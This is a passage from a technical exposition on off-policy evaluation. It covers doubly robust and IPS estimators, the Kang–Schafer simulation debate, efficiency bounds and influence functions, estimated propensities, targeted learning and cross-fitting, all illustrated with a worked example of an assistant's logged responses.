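The third and fourth rows match self-normalised IPS and the optimal constant baseline. The prediction that minimises the variance, 0.62, would give a poor estimate of V in the direct method, but it works here because the weighted residuals correct its average.

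Farajtabar and colleagues tested the method on classification data converted into logs. On a set of handwritten digits, with a uniformly random logging policy, the root mean squared error was 0.045 for IPS and 0.041 for a DR estimator with an ordinary fit. Weighting the fit towards the target policy's actions reduced the DR error to 0.031, and choosing the fit to minimise the estimator's variance reduced it to 0.014. On a set of vehicle silhouettes, changing from the weighted fit to the variance-minimising fit reduced the error only from 0.060 to 0.055. The method assumes known propensities and does not correct the bias that arises when they are wrong.

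### Early experiments on logged decisions

Dudík and colleagues tested the estimator in papers published in 2011 and 2014. The results are old and the reward models were linear, but they show when the correction helps. The first test used the nine classification datasets described earlier, which ranged in size from 214 examples of glass to 20,000 images of letters. They trained a classifier on one half of each dataset to serve as the target policy, and fitted the reward model on the same half. They then estimated the classifier's error rate on the other half, using one revealed outcome per example, and repeated this 500 times.

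Dudík and colleagues report a root mean squared error of 0.030 for DR on the letter dataset, compared with 0.049 for IPS and 0.213 for the direct method. On the glass dataset, the errors were 0.142 for DR, 0.194 for IPS and 0.147 for the direct method. The direct method had a lower error than IPS on this dataset and the next smallest one. DR had a lower error than IPS on seven of the nine datasets, tied on one and was slightly worse on handwritten digits (0.016 against 0.015).

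The variance formula suggests why the gains differed so much. The experiment scored a wrong label as 1 and a right one as 0, so an accurate classifier mostly scored 0. IPS is the DR estimator with a model that always predicts 0. For an accurate classifier, that prediction was already fairly good, and a rough linear model could improve on it only slightly.

The second test used data on visits to a web portal in March 2010, covering about 3.9 million browser cookies with some 5,000 features each. The true average was 23.8 visits. Dudík and colleagues hid most of the visit counts, using known probabilities that depended on the features, and estimated the average from samples of 0.01% to 5% of the data. DR reduced the root mean squared error of IPS by 13.6% on average. Both had little bias, so the improvement came from lower variance.

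The third was a real log of 1.2 million search queries from July 2011, in which a randomised policy chose whether a web link, a news item or a film snippet appeared first. As a check, the team estimated the value of the logging policy itself, which they knew from its average reward. Relative to a true value of 1, the direct method gave 1.213, IPS 0.995 and DR 0.974. The standard errors of the last two were about 0.013, so DR was roughly two standard errors too low. Dudík and colleagues attribute this to the recorded probabilities, which engineering constraints had made slightly inaccurate. Errors in these probabilities multiply the reward model's error, which was sizeable here, at about a fifth of the true value.

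### When both models are somewhat wrong

Bang and Robins recommended doubly robust estimators for routine use in 2005, arguing that they give an analyst "two chances" to be nearly right. Kang and Schafer tested this claim with a simulation in which both models were wrong but looked acceptable. They estimated the average outcome in a population when only about half of its members reported theirs. In policy terms, the outcome is the reward, reporting is the action, and the target policy always takes that action.

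Four independent normal variables determined both the outcome and the probability of reporting it. The true mean was 210, but the mean among those who reported was 200. The analyst saw only distorted versions of these variables, and used them to fit a linear model for the outcome and a logistic model for the propensity. Neither model was obviously wrong. In one sample, the linear model explained 81% of the variance in the reported outcomes, and each model's fitted values correlated at about 0.9 with those from the correct model. The table gives the root mean squared error over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people each.

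| Models | Regression (direct method) | Self-normalised weighting | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1.17 | 1.81 | 1.17 |
| Only the outcome model wrong | 1.72 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Only the propensity model wrong | 1.17 | 12.10 | 1.49 |
| Both wrong | 1.72 | 12.10 | 157.21 |

The first three rows are consistent with double robustness. In the last row, DR's error was about ninety times that of regression. DR's error was also larger with 1,000 people than with 200, where it was 13. Kang and Schafer tried several other doubly robust estimators, and some had errors as low as 2 or 3, but none beat the regression.

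Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, reran the simulation and traced the large errors to a few weights. Two of their 1,000 samples produced DR estimates of −2,213 and −175 for a mean of 210, each because of one person. One of these people had a true inverse propensity of 38.7 and a fitted one of 17,068. In the bias formula, that multiplies the outcome model's error for such a person by about −440. Removing the two samples reduced the variance from 6,854 to 890. Because a few samples matter so much, even the error reported in a simulation table is unreliable. Robins and colleagues found a root mean squared error of 84 for the same estimator, compared with 157 in the original simulation.

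They also swapped the groups, so that the analyst saw the outcomes of only the people whose outcomes had been missing. With both models wrong, regression now had an error of 5.2 and the standard DR estimator 3.4, and every other doubly robust estimator in the comparison also beat regression. Plain IPS had the lowest error, 2.5, although it had the highest in the original version. The ranking depended on details of the data that an analyst would not know. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, also point out that the theory gives no guarantee when both models are wrong, and that a simulation can favour either side.

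Robins and colleagues suggested that Kang and Schafer had been lucky or had picked a favourable example. Kang and Schafer's *Rejoinder* (2007) denies this. They had modelled the example on a study of dieting and body mass among adolescents, and had expected it to show the benefits of using two models. They also did not recommend regression for routine use. Regression did well in their example because its predictions were too high for some of the missing people and too low for others, and these errors mostly cancelled. In the swapped version its predictions were too high almost throughout, but a plot of the residuals against the fitted propensities showed the problem. When Kang and Schafer added functions of the propensity as predictors, the regression's error fell from 5.2 to 2.8, below that of every DR estimator in the comparison.

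An estimator's error also depends on how it uses the weights. The ordinary DR estimate can fall outside the range of possible rewards. For the log of ten requests with two successful worked answers, IPS gave 120%, and DR with a prediction of 0.767 gives 105%. Robins and colleagues show that an estimator of a success rate cannot be both exactly unbiased and certain to stay between 0 and 1, and argue for giving up unbiasedness when the weights are highly variable. In their rerun of the original simulation with both models wrong, dividing the weighted residuals by the sum of the weights reduced the error from 84 to 14. Using the weights to fit the regression, instead of adding a correction afterwards, reduced it to 3.3. Tsiatis and Davidian suggest a hybrid that uses only the regression wherever the fitted propensity is below a threshold.

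The failure in this simulation came from propensities that the analyst had to estimate, some of them close to zero. If a system draws its actions at random and records the true probabilities, the analyst doesn't need to estimate them, and a poor reward model reduces precision without adding bias. For analysts who must estimate the propensities and so lack this guarantee, Robins and colleagues advise fitting several propensity models and several outcome models, then computing the DR estimate for every pair. If one propensity model is right, its estimates should agree, apart from noise, whichever outcome model is used. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because noise from highly variable weights can hide a large difference.

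## The efficiency bound and which estimators reach it

With a perfect reward model, the doubly robust estimator has a variance of 1.37 per observation in the assistant example. This is the semiparametric efficiency bound, the smallest variance that any regular estimator can have in large logs when the analyst assumes nothing about the form of the reward function. For a fixed target policy, the bound is

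E[w² σ²(x,a)] + Var(v(x))

where σ²(x,a) is the variance of the reward given the context and action, and v(x) = Σ_a π(a|x) q(x,a) is the target policy's mean reward in context x. Knowing the propensities does not lower this bound, and DR is only one of several estimators that can reach it.

### The hardest one-parameter problem

The bound extends a classical result about models with one unknown number. Suppose that an analyst knows the distribution of the log exactly, apart from a number θ. The score of a record is the derivative, with respect to θ, of the logarithm of that record's probability. The variance of the score is the Fisher information, which measures how much one record reveals about θ on average. By the Cramér–Rao bound, every unbiased estimator of V then has a variance of at least

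(dV/dθ)² / (n × information)

For example, the analyst might know everything about the assistant's log except the success rate of worked answers to hard requests. Hard requests are half of the traffic, so each one-point change in this rate changes V by half a point. Worked answers to hard requests make up 5% of the records, and their rewards have a variance of 0.24, so the information per record is 0.05/0.24, or 0.208. The variance per observation is therefore at least 0.5²/0.208 = 1.20. The table repeats the calculation for the other two numbers that determine V.

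| The only unknown | dV/dθ | Information per record | Lowest variance per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on hard requests | 0.5 | 0.208 | 1.20 |
| Success rate on easy requests | 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.16 |
| Share of easy requests | 0.2 | 4 | 0.01 |

An analyst who knows none of the three numbers has a harder problem than any row describes. The scores for the three numbers are uncorrelated, so the three variances add up to 1.37.

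When contexts are rich, the reward function cannot be reduced to a short list of rates, so the log has infinitely many unknowns. Statisticians handle this with one-parameter submodels, an idea that Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*, credits to Stein (1956). A submodel is a smooth path in the set of possible distributions that passes through the true one. Estimating V along one path is never harder than estimating it over the whole set, so the Cramér–Rao bound for any path is also a lower limit for the full problem. The efficiency bound is the highest of these limits (*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, 2019).

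In the assistant's log, the hardest path changes all three numbers together. For every 2.4-point rise in the success rate on hard requests, the success rate on easy requests rises by 0.32 points and the share of easy requests by 0.05 points. A path that raises both success rates equally is much easier, with a limit of only 0.56, because the many worked answers to easy requests make the change easier to detect. These paths are used for a proof and can't be fitted to data, because each starts from the true distribution, which the analyst does not know.

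### What a regular estimator is

An estimator can beat the bound at a single value of V by moving nearby estimates to that value. Suppose an analyst with 10,000 records reports exactly 0.70 whenever an efficient estimate falls within 0.1 of it, and narrows this margin slowly as the log grows. The reported value has almost no error if V is 0.70. But the analyst still reports 0.70 almost every time if V is 0.72, and the squared error multiplied by n is then 4.0, about three times the bound.

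Regularity rules out such estimators. An estimator is regular if √n(V̂ − V) approaches the same distribution when the true distribution shifts by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Kennedy also gives a version of the bound that covers every estimator, regular or not. In large samples, n times the worst mean squared error over a small neighbourhood of the true distribution cannot fall below the efficiency bound, so an estimator that beats the bound at one distribution must do worse at others nearby.

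### Deriving the influence function

A general path multiplies the probability of each record z by 1 + εh(z), where h has mean zero and is the score of the path. Suppose V changes at the rate E[φh] along every path, for some mean-zero function φ. The Cramér–Rao limit for the path is then E[φh]²/E[h²]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this limit is at most E[φ²], and it equals E[φ²] when h = φ. The hardest path therefore changes the probability of each record by a fraction proportional to φ, and the efficiency bound is the variance of φ. Statisticians call φ the efficient influence function.

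Hines, Dukes and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying statistical learning based on efficient influence functions*, recommend finding φ by mixing a small amount of one record into the distribution and differentiating. To apply this to V, treat the contexts as discrete and write

V = Σ_x p(x) Σ_a π(a|x) q(x,a)

where p(x) is the share of traffic with context x. Now replace a small fraction t of the distribution with copies of one record, (x̃, ã, r̃). This changes V in two ways.

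The mix of contexts shifts towards x̃. At t = 0, p(x̃) grows at the rate 1 − p(x̃), and every other p(x) shrinks at the rate p(x). Since the target policy earns v(x̃) in context x̃ and V on average, V changes at the rate v(x̃) − V.

The mean reward for action ã in context x̃ also moves towards r̃. Records with this context and action make up a share p(x̃)π0(ã|x̃) of the log, so their mean changes at the rate (r̃ − q(x̃,ã)) / [p(x̃)π0(ã|x̃)]. This mean has the coefficient p(x̃)π(ã|x̃) in the formula for V. Multiplying the rate by this coefficient cancels p(x̃) and leaves w(x̃,ã)(r̃ − q(x̃,ã)).

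Adding both effects and dropping the tildes gives

φ(x,a,r) = w(x,a)(r − q(x,a)) + v(x) − V

Kennedy obtains the same function with the product rule of calculus. Treating the contexts as discrete is a shortcut, but Hines and colleagues explain that replacing the single record with a very narrow distribution around it justifies the method for continuous contexts too.

For a failed worked answer to a hard request, φ = 10 × (0 − 0.6) + 0.6 − 0.7 = −6.1, so adding one such record to a log of 1,000 should lower the estimate by about 0.006. When we add it, the success rate for such answers drops from 30 out of 50 to 30 out of 51, the share of hard requests rises slightly, and the estimate falls from 0.700 to 0.694, as predicted. A short reply has a φ of only +0.1 or −0.1 because it affects the estimate only through the mix of easy and hard requests.

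The term w(r − q) averages zero for every context and action, so it is uncorrelated with v(x) − V, and the variance of φ is the sum of their variances, E[w²σ²] + Var(v). Worked answers to hard requests are 5% of the assistant's records but account for 88% of this variance. Narita, Yasui and Yata (2018), in *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback*, prove the same bound for logs from a class of bandit algorithms. Their proof requires every propensity to exceed some fixed positive number and the squared rewards to have a finite mean.

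Some quantities have no influence function with finite variance. Hines and colleagues give the example of a mean outcome at one exact value of a continuous variable, such as q(x,a) for a single x. Almost no records lie close to that value, so an estimator's error generally shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. V is easier to estimate than the reward function q because V averages over contexts.

### Why knowing the propensities does not lower the bound

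The extra record in the derivation also changed how often the log showed action ã in context x̃, but this did not affect V, because the formula for V does not contain the propensities. The efficiency bound is therefore the same whether or not the analyst knows the propensities. Hahn (1998), in *On the Role of the Propensity Score in Efficient Semiparametric Estimation*, proved the corresponding result for the average treatment effect, the difference in mean outcome between treating everyone and treating nobody.

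Knowing the propensities does not lower the bound, because the hardest path leaves them unchanged. This knowledge rules out every path along which the propensities change, so it could lower the bound only by ruling out the hardest one. Within a context, φ has the same mean, v(x) − V, for every action, so the hardest path multiplies the joint probability of the context and each action by the same factor, which keeps the propensities fixed. In the assistant's log, the hardest path changed two success rates and the share of easy requests, and the bound is 1.37 whether or not the recorded propensities, 0.5 and 0.1, are known.

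Knowledge about rewards, by contrast, can lower the bound. If the analyst knew that worked answers succeed exactly 20 percentage points more often on easy requests than on hard ones, the two success rates could only move together. That would rule out the hardest path and reduce the bound from 1.37 to 0.57.

Hahn's result applies to a target policy fixed in advance. It fails for quantities that depend on the logging policy, such as the average effect of a treatment on the people who received it. A similar quantity in the assistant's log is the success rate among requests that received worked answers, which is 0.767. Knowing the propensities reduces the lowest variance for estimating it from 0.596 to 0.581, because the analyst can then use all the requests, including those that received short replies, to learn the mix of difficulty. The result also fails for a target policy defined relative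 to the logging policy, such as one that doubles its rate of worked answers.

Known propensities still protect DR from a wrong reward model. They also relax the requirement on how fast the reward model must improve, which the next section covers.

### Why estimated propensities make IPS more precise

IPS with the true propensities has a variance of 3.31 in the example, far above the bound. Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003) proved in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score* that weighting by a suitable estimate of the propensities reaches the bound, even when the analyst knows the true ones. This is surprising because it replaces the correct propensities with noisy estimates.

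Suppose a log of 1,000 requests contains 500 hard ones, and by chance 60 of these receive worked answers instead of the expected 50. If 36 of the 60 succeed, IPS with the true propensity of 0.1 adds 36 × 10/1,000 = 0.36 to the estimate, when the correct contribution is 0.30. Using the observed frequency of worked answers, 60/500 = 0.12, reduces each one's weight from 10 to 8.33 and makes the contribution exactly 0.30. Chance variation in the number of worked answers accounts for 1.94 of the 3.31, and using the observed frequencies removes it, leaving 1.37.

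Narita and colleagues show in their proof that, in large logs, IPS with well-estimated propensities behaves like IPS with the true propensities minus the average of w(x,a)q(x,a) − v(x). DR with a perfect reward model subtracts the same quantity, so IPS with well-estimated propensities achieves the same reduction in variance without a reward model.

Hirano and colleagues attribute the gain to information that ordinary IPS leaves unused. With a known propensity of 0.1, about 50 of the 500 hard requests should have received worked answers. Ordinary IPS uses the 0.1 to compute weights but does not correct for the difference between 50 and the actual count. Hirano and colleagues show, in a simple example with a yes-or-no context, that estimated weights give the same answer as a method that makes the reweighted log match the known propensities.

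Self-normalised IPS removes only part of this noise, because it rescales the weights over the whole log. Rescaling them separately for easy and hard requests gives the same estimate as using the observed frequencies and reaches 1.37.

The propensity model has to be flexible enough to describe the logging policy. A model that ignores difficulty would assign every request a propensity of 0.30, and IPS would return the biased plain average of 0.767. For continuous contexts, Hirano and colleagues use a logistic model that gains polynomial terms as the log grows. Their proof requires the true propensity to be smoother when contexts have more variables, with at least seven continuous derivatives per variable, or 70 for a context with ten variables. These conditions are sufficient for the theorem but may not be necessary.

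Narita and colleagues tried the method on data from CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising company whose bandit algorithm chose among four designs for each advertisement. They used one week of data from April 2018 to learn which design should work best in each context. They then applied self-normalised IPS to the following three days of data to estimate the click rate of a policy that always chose that design. The sample size was 57,619, and all click rates were reported as multiples of an undisclosed constant.

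| Propensities | Estimated click rate and 95% interval | Reduction in interval width |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1.140 ± 0.171 | – |
| Random forest | 1.194 ± 0.159 | 7% |
| Gradient boosting | 1.197 ± 0.131 | 23% |
| Ridge logistic regression | 1.108 ± 0.113 | 34% |

Narrowing an interval by 34% would otherwise take about 2.3 times as much data. But nobody ran the new policy, so the experiment cannot be used to check whether the narrower intervals contain its true click rate as often as they should. The choice of propensity model also affected the estimate, which ranged from 1.108 to 1.197. Narita and colleagues suggest trying several models and seeing which is most efficient. An analyst who does this and reports only the narrowest interval risks overstating the precision.

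### When each estimator reaches the bound

Efficient regular estimators all have φ as their influence function, as *Statistically Efficient Off-Policy Policy Gradients* (2020) notes, so the difference between any two of them shrinks faster than 1/√n. With a few discrete contexts, they can be identical. In the assistant's log, IPS with observed frequencies, the direct method with separate success rates, and DR with the same rates all give the same estimate. In a working-paper version of their article, Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2000) pointed out this equivalence between weighting and adjusting for the contexts directly.

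DR can be derived from the influence function through what Hines and colleagues call a one-step correction. The analyst starts with the direct method's estimate, V̂, then estimates φ for every record and adds the average of these values to V̂. The terms v̂(x) − V̂ sum to zero, so the correction is just the average weighted residual. With true propensities and a reward model fitted on separate data, DR reaches the bound if the model converges to q, however slowly. If the model converges to some other function, the variance remains above the bound. With estimated propensities, DR reaches the bound only if the propensity and reward models both converge to the true functions fast enough.

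The direct method can reach the bound without any weights. Hahn's efficient estimators take this form, filling in the missing outcomes with flexible estimates and averaging the completed data. But machine-learning methods usually aim for accurate predictions, which often improve when the method accepts some bias in return for less noise. Hines and colleagues warn that the resulting bias in the final average may shrink too slowly for valid confidence intervals.

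For instance, suppose the assistant's 500 worked answers to hard requests cover 100 kinds of request, with five answers each. A model might pull each kind's observed success rate towards the overall rate of 0.767 to reduce noise. If it pulls them by the amount that minimises squared prediction error, the average prediction for hard requests rises from 0.60 to about 0.71. Even if the predictions for easy requests are correct, the direct method then gives 0.753 instead of 0.70, which is too high by more than four times the standard error at the efficiency bound. DR with the true propensities would correct this error.

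A direct method with a simpler model can have a variance below 1.37 if the model is correct. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, call an estimator locally efficient if it reaches the bound when its reward model is correct, and they count both the direct method and DR as locally efficient. But correct assumptions about q can lower the bound. If the model assumes the known 20-point gap between easy and hard requests, an ordinary fit gives the direct method a variance of about 0.59. If the analyst wrongly assumes a gap of 10 points, the estimate converges to 0.733, and the standard error at 10,000 requests is only about 0.008.

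Narita and colleagues show that IPS with the true propensities reaches the bound only when w(x,a)q(x,a) equals v(x) for every action in every context. If the target policy always takes one action, this means that the logging policy must always take it too, or that the action's mean reward must be zero. The practical way for IPS to reach the bound is to weight by estimated propensities, which *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) describes as the normal practice for both IPS and DR.

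Targeted maximum likelihood estimation, which van der Laan and Rubin introduced in 2006, adjusts the reward model instead of correcting its average afterwards. For a success rate, the analyst converts each initial prediction to log-odds, adds ε times the importance weight, and chooses ε by logistic regression on the logged rewards. This choice makes the weighted residuals sum to zero. The analyst then applies the direct method to the adjusted predictions.

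The crude reward model predicts 0.767 for every worked answer. The regression gives ε of about −0.055, which changes the predictions to 0.746 for easy requests and 0.654 for hard ones. Both are still wrong, but their average under the target policy is 0.70. The variance is 1.38, compared with 1.50 for ordinary DR with the same crude model. The targeted estimator reaches the bound under essentially the same conditions as DR, and it keeps the estimate within the range of possible rewards. For the log of ten requests in which DR gave a success rate of 105%, it would give 100%. *More Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation through Regularized Targeted Learning* (2019) extends the method to multi-step interactions.

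Local efficiency does not guarantee precision when the reward model is wrong. Tan's remedy, described earlier, in effect scales the reward model's predictions by one coefficient. Kallus and Uehara also add a constant, replacing q̂ with ζ1 + ζ2q̂ and choosing both coefficients to minimise the estimated variance. In large logs with known propensities, their estimator is at least as precise as plain IPS, self-normalised IPS and DR, and it still reaches the bound if the reward model is correct. They also propose a version based on empirical likelihood that keeps the estimate within the range of possible rewards.

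All these results describe logs large enough for a model to learn the reward function or the propensities. Wang and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which contexts practically never repeat and the mean reward need not follow any pattern. They proved that the worst-case mean squared error is then at least

(E[w²σ²] + E[w²R²]) / (700n)

where R(x,a) is the largest mean reward possible for that context and action. The term in R² remains even when the rewards contain no noise, and IPS and DR are already within a constant factor of the best possible worst-case error. The factor of 700 makes the formula too loose for calculating a standard error. It does show that 1.37 may be out of reach at realistic sample sizes if contexts have many features and the reward model cannot learn from them.

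### Efficient estimates can still be imprecise

An efficient estimator uses all the information in the log, but the log may not contain much. The table compares the assistant's estimators with a live trial of the target policy. The last column shows the number of live requests that would give the same precision as 10,000 logged ones.

| Estimator | Variance per observation | Standard error at 10,000 requests | Equivalent live requests |
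|---|---|---|---|
| IPS, true propensities | 3.31 | 0.0182 | 630 |
| DR, crude reward model | 1.50 | 0.0122 | 1,400 |
| Self-normalised IPS, true propensities | 1.42 | 0.0119 | 1,480 |
| Targeted estimator, crude reward model | 1.38 | 0.0118 | 1,520 |
| Efficiency bound | 1.37 | 0.0117 | 1,530 |
| Live trial | 0.21 | 0.0046 | 10,000 |

Even at the bound, 10,000 logged requests carry about as much information about V as 1,500 live ones. Matching a live trial of 10,000 requests would take about 65,000 logged requests with an efficient estimator, or 158,000 with IPS.

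The gap comes from the term E[w²σ²]. When the target policy takes one action per context, halving a propensity doubles that context's contribution. If the assistant had sent worked answers to only 1% of hard requests, the bound would be 12.17 and the standard error 0.035, and 10,000 logged requests would give about as much precision as 170 live ones. A better reward model could not lower the bound, which already assumes the analyst uses the best one. If the context and action fully determine the reward, however, E[w²σ²] is zero and the weights do not affect the bound.

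Changing how the log is collected can therefore reduce variance more than changing the estimator. Replacing the crude reward model with a perfect one lowers DR's variance from 1.50 to 1.37, or by about 8%. If the logging policy sent worked answers to 20% of hard requests instead of 10%, the bound would fall from 1.37 to 0.77, or by 44%.

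## Cross-fitting and the product-rate condition

With true propensities, the doubly robust estimator reaches the efficiency bound if its reward model comes from separate data and converges to q. An analyst usually has only one log, and cross-fitting makes it possible to use that log for both fitting and evaluation. The analyst fits the nuisance functions on some folds, evaluates them on the held-out fold, and rotates the folds so that every record contributes to the estimate. If the log contains correct propensities, the usual confidence interval is then valid in large logs. If the analyst has to estimate the propensities, the interval also needs the product-rate condition, which requires the product of the errors in the reward model and the propensities to shrink faster than 1/√n.

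Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues turned these ideas into a general method in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016; journal version 2018). They called it double machine learning because it uses machine learning for two prediction problems, which in off-policy evaluation are predicting the reward and predicting the logged action. They trace sample splitting to Bickel, who in 1982 estimated nuisance functions on a small part of the sample, and to Schick, who in 1986 used two equal halves. Zheng and van der Laan applied a form of it to targeted estimation in 2011.

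### The procedure

1. Split the n interactions at random into K folds of equal size, typically 5 or 10 folds.
2. For each fold, fit the reward model q̂ on all the records outside it. If the log lacks propensities, fit a propensity model p̂ on the same outside records.
3. For each record inside the fold, compute the score ψ̂_i = Σ_a π(a|x_i) q̂(x_i,a) + [π(a_i|x_i)/p̂(a_i|x_i)] · (r_i − q̂(x_i,a_i)). If the log contains propensities, use them in place of p̂.
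4. Average the scores of all n records to get V̂.
5. Compute the standard error as √(Σ_i (ψ̂_i − V̂)²)/n. The 95% interval is V̂ ± 1.96 standard errors.

In this section, a score is one record's term in the DR estimate, whereas the previous section used the word for the derivative of a log-probability. If the assistant's reward model predicts 0.80 for easy requests and 0.60 for hard ones, a successful worked answer to a hard request scores 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.6, a failed one scores −5.4, and a short reply scores 0.6. Over 1,000 typical requests, the scores average 0.70 with a variance of 1.37, which gives a standard error of 0.037.

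Step 4 pools the scores from all the folds, but one could instead compute a separate estimate in each fold and average the K estimates. Velez (2024), in *Debiased Machine Learning with Many Cross-Fitting Folds*, notes that the two versions are identical for average treatment effects, and the same algebra applies to V. They differ for many quantities that are ratios. In Velez's simulation of one such quantity, when the estimates from 30 folds were averaged, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in less than 87% of samples, while pooling kept this share close to 95%. Self-normalising the weights also makes the estimate a ratio, so dividing by the sum of the weights over the whole log is safer than dividing within each fold.

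### How fitting and scoring on the same records can fail

Suppose every request to the assistant has unique text. A very flexible reward model might memorise the outcome of each worked answer in its training data and predict the average, 0.767, for any other request. If the analyst fits and scores this model on the same 1,000 requests, the residual of every logged worked answer is zero, so the weighted correction is zero too. The DR estimate is then 0.767, even though the propensities are correct. Its standard error is 0.007, about a ninth of the actual error.

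With cross-fitting, the model is not trained on the held-out requests, so it predicts about 0.767 for all of them. This prediction is too low for easy requests and too high for hard ones, and the correction uses the held-out residuals to bring the estimate back to about 0.70.

Milder overfitting can also cause bias. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated estimating a treatment effect with a model that moved each prediction slightly towards that record's own outcome. The model's error shrank almost as fast as 1/√n, yet the estimates were clearly biased when the same records were used for both fitting and estimation. Two-fold cross-fitting removed the bias and left the spread of the estimates about the same.

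### Three parts of the error

Let ψ(z) be the score of a record z = (x,a,r) computed with the true nuisance functions, and ψ̂(z) the score computed with the fitted ones. The error of the estimate is then the sum of a sample average S, an empirical-process term B and a remainder R:

V̂ − V = S + B + R

S = (1/n) Σ_i ψ(z_i) − V

B = (1/n) Σ_i [ψ̂(z_i) − ψ(z_i)] − E[ψ̂(z) − ψ(z)]

R = E[ψ̂(z)] − V

The expectations are over a new record, with the fitted functions held fixed. With K folds, the same split applies within each fold, and the analyst averages the results.

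S is the error that would remain if the analyst knew both nuisance functions. It is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so √n·S approaches a normal distribution whose variance is the efficiency bound. The usual interval is valid if B and R both shrink faster than 1/√n, so that they are negligible next to S.

Cross-fitting controls B by fitting the functions on the other folds, so that the held-out records are fresh draws. Given the fitted functions, B within a fold is an average of independent terms with mean zero, and its variance is at most E[(ψ̂ − ψ)²] divided by the number of records in the fold. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity lands many standard deviations from its mean, shows that B shrinks faster than 1/√n as long as ψ̂ converges to ψ, at any rate. Kennedy considers this argument more transparent than the older ones because it uses only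 means and variances. For example, if ψ̂ differs from ψ by 0.3 in root mean square, B has a standard deviation of about 0.003 at 10,000 requests, compared with 0.0117 for S.

*Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2022) estimates a policy's value under the worst plausible change in its environment, and it breaks the error down further. One piece comes from the reward model's errors under the true weights, and another from reward noise multiplied by errors in the weights. Both average zero on held-out records. Without cross-fitting, the fitted functions would depend on the records they score, so these two pieces might not average zero.

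The older way to control B without splitting the data was to assume a Donsker condition, which limits how complex the fitted functions can be. *On Doubly Robust Inference for Double Machine Learning in Semiparametric Regression* (2021) points out that nobody knows whether many common machine-learning methods satisfy such conditions. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that even a linear model can violate them if its number of features grows with the sample size.

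Cross-fitting does not remove R. This is the bias that the fitted functions would cause on fresh data, so the formula for the DR estimator's bias applies. Writing ŵ = π/p̂ for the estimated weight and averaging over logged contexts and actions gives

R = E[(w(x,a) − ŵ(x,a)) · (q̂(x,a) − q(x,a))]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|R| ≤ ‖ŵ − w‖ · ‖q̂ − q‖, where ‖f‖ = √E[f(x,a)²]

Each factor is an L2 (root-mean-square) error over the logged interactions. In the assistant's log, suppose the propensity for hard requests is recorded as 0.2 instead of 0.1 and the reward model ignores context. The weights then have an error of 1.12. The reward model has an error of 0.041, counting only worked answers because short replies have zero weight. The bound is the product of these errors, 0.046, and the actual bias is 0.042.

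If the two models are never wrong on the same request, R is zero even if both L2 errors are positive. The product-rate condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a negligible remainder.

Because R is a product, halving both errors cuts the bound to a quarter, whereas halving the reward model's error only halves the bias of the direct method. The underlying property is that, at the true nuisance functions, a small change in either function has no first-order effect on the average score. Chernozhukov and colleagues call this Neyman orthogonality.

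### When the log contains the propensities

If the system recorded the correct propensities, ŵ equals w and R is zero. The reward model then doesn't have to improve at any particular rate, or even approach the true reward function, as long as it converges to some fixed function q̄ as the log grows. The error behaves like S with q̄ in place of q. This is still an average of independent mean-zero terms, so the estimate has root-n normality and the standard error from step 5 is valid in large logs.

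As explained in the previous section, if the model converges to a wrong limit, the variance usually stays above the efficiency bound. It reaches the bound only if the model's error multiplied by the weight is the same for every action in a context. This happens, for instance, when the target and logging policies are identical and the model overestimates every action in a context by the same amount.

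Qiu (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Bounds for Augmented Inverse Probability Weighted Estimators' Wald-Confidence Interval Coverage*, studied this case for randomised trials. If a Donsker condition holds, the DR estimator has the same limiting distribution with and without cross-fitting, but coverage in simulations has often been better with it. Qiu attributes the difference to the standard error. Without cross-fitting, the model is fitted and scored on the same records, which tends to make the residuals too small, so the interval may be too narrow. Held-out residuals also contain the random variation of the fitted model, so if the model converges slowly, the estimated variance is somewhat too large and the interval too wide. Qiu proves the result for cross-fitting but gives only a heuristic argument that the standard error is too small without it.

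Qiu also derived upper bounds on how far coverage can be from 95%. If the reward model converges to some function as fast as 1/√n and has well-behaved tails, the gap shrinks at nearly that rate, even if the function is wrong. For very flexible models, the bounds shrink more slowly without cross-fitting than with it. But these are only upper bounds, so this does not prove that actual coverage is worse without cross-fitting.

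Cross-fitting brought a modest benefit in at least one comparison. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) tested the usual confidence intervals on a benchmark based on the Infant Health and Development Program, a trial of support for premature babies. Coverage was not detectably below 95% even without cross-fitting, and cross-fitting raised it.

### When the analyst estimates the propensities

With estimated propensities, the remainder is no longer zero, and its size depends on both models. Suppose the L2 error of the weights shrinks like n^(−α) and that of the reward model like n^(−β). The bound on R then shrinks like n^(−(α+β)), so the product-rate condition holds if α + β is greater than 1/2.

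A common form of the requirement is that both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4). This is sufficient, but one error can shrink more slowly if the other shrinks fast enough that their product still shrinks faster than 1/√n. At exactly n^(−1/4) each, the product shrinks like 1/√n, which is just too slow. The table shows the bound multiplied by √n, with the constants in both rates set to 1. This number must approach zero for the interval to be valid.

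| α (weights) | β (reward model) | α + β | √n × bound at n = 10,000 | √n × bound at n = 1,000,000 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Holds |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.50 | Holds |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Fails |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.58 | 2.00 | Fails |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Holds |

The last row describes a propensity model with a fixed number of coefficients and the correct form, such as a logistic regression that matches how the logging system works. Its error shrinks like 1/√n, so the reward model only has to converge to q, however slowly.

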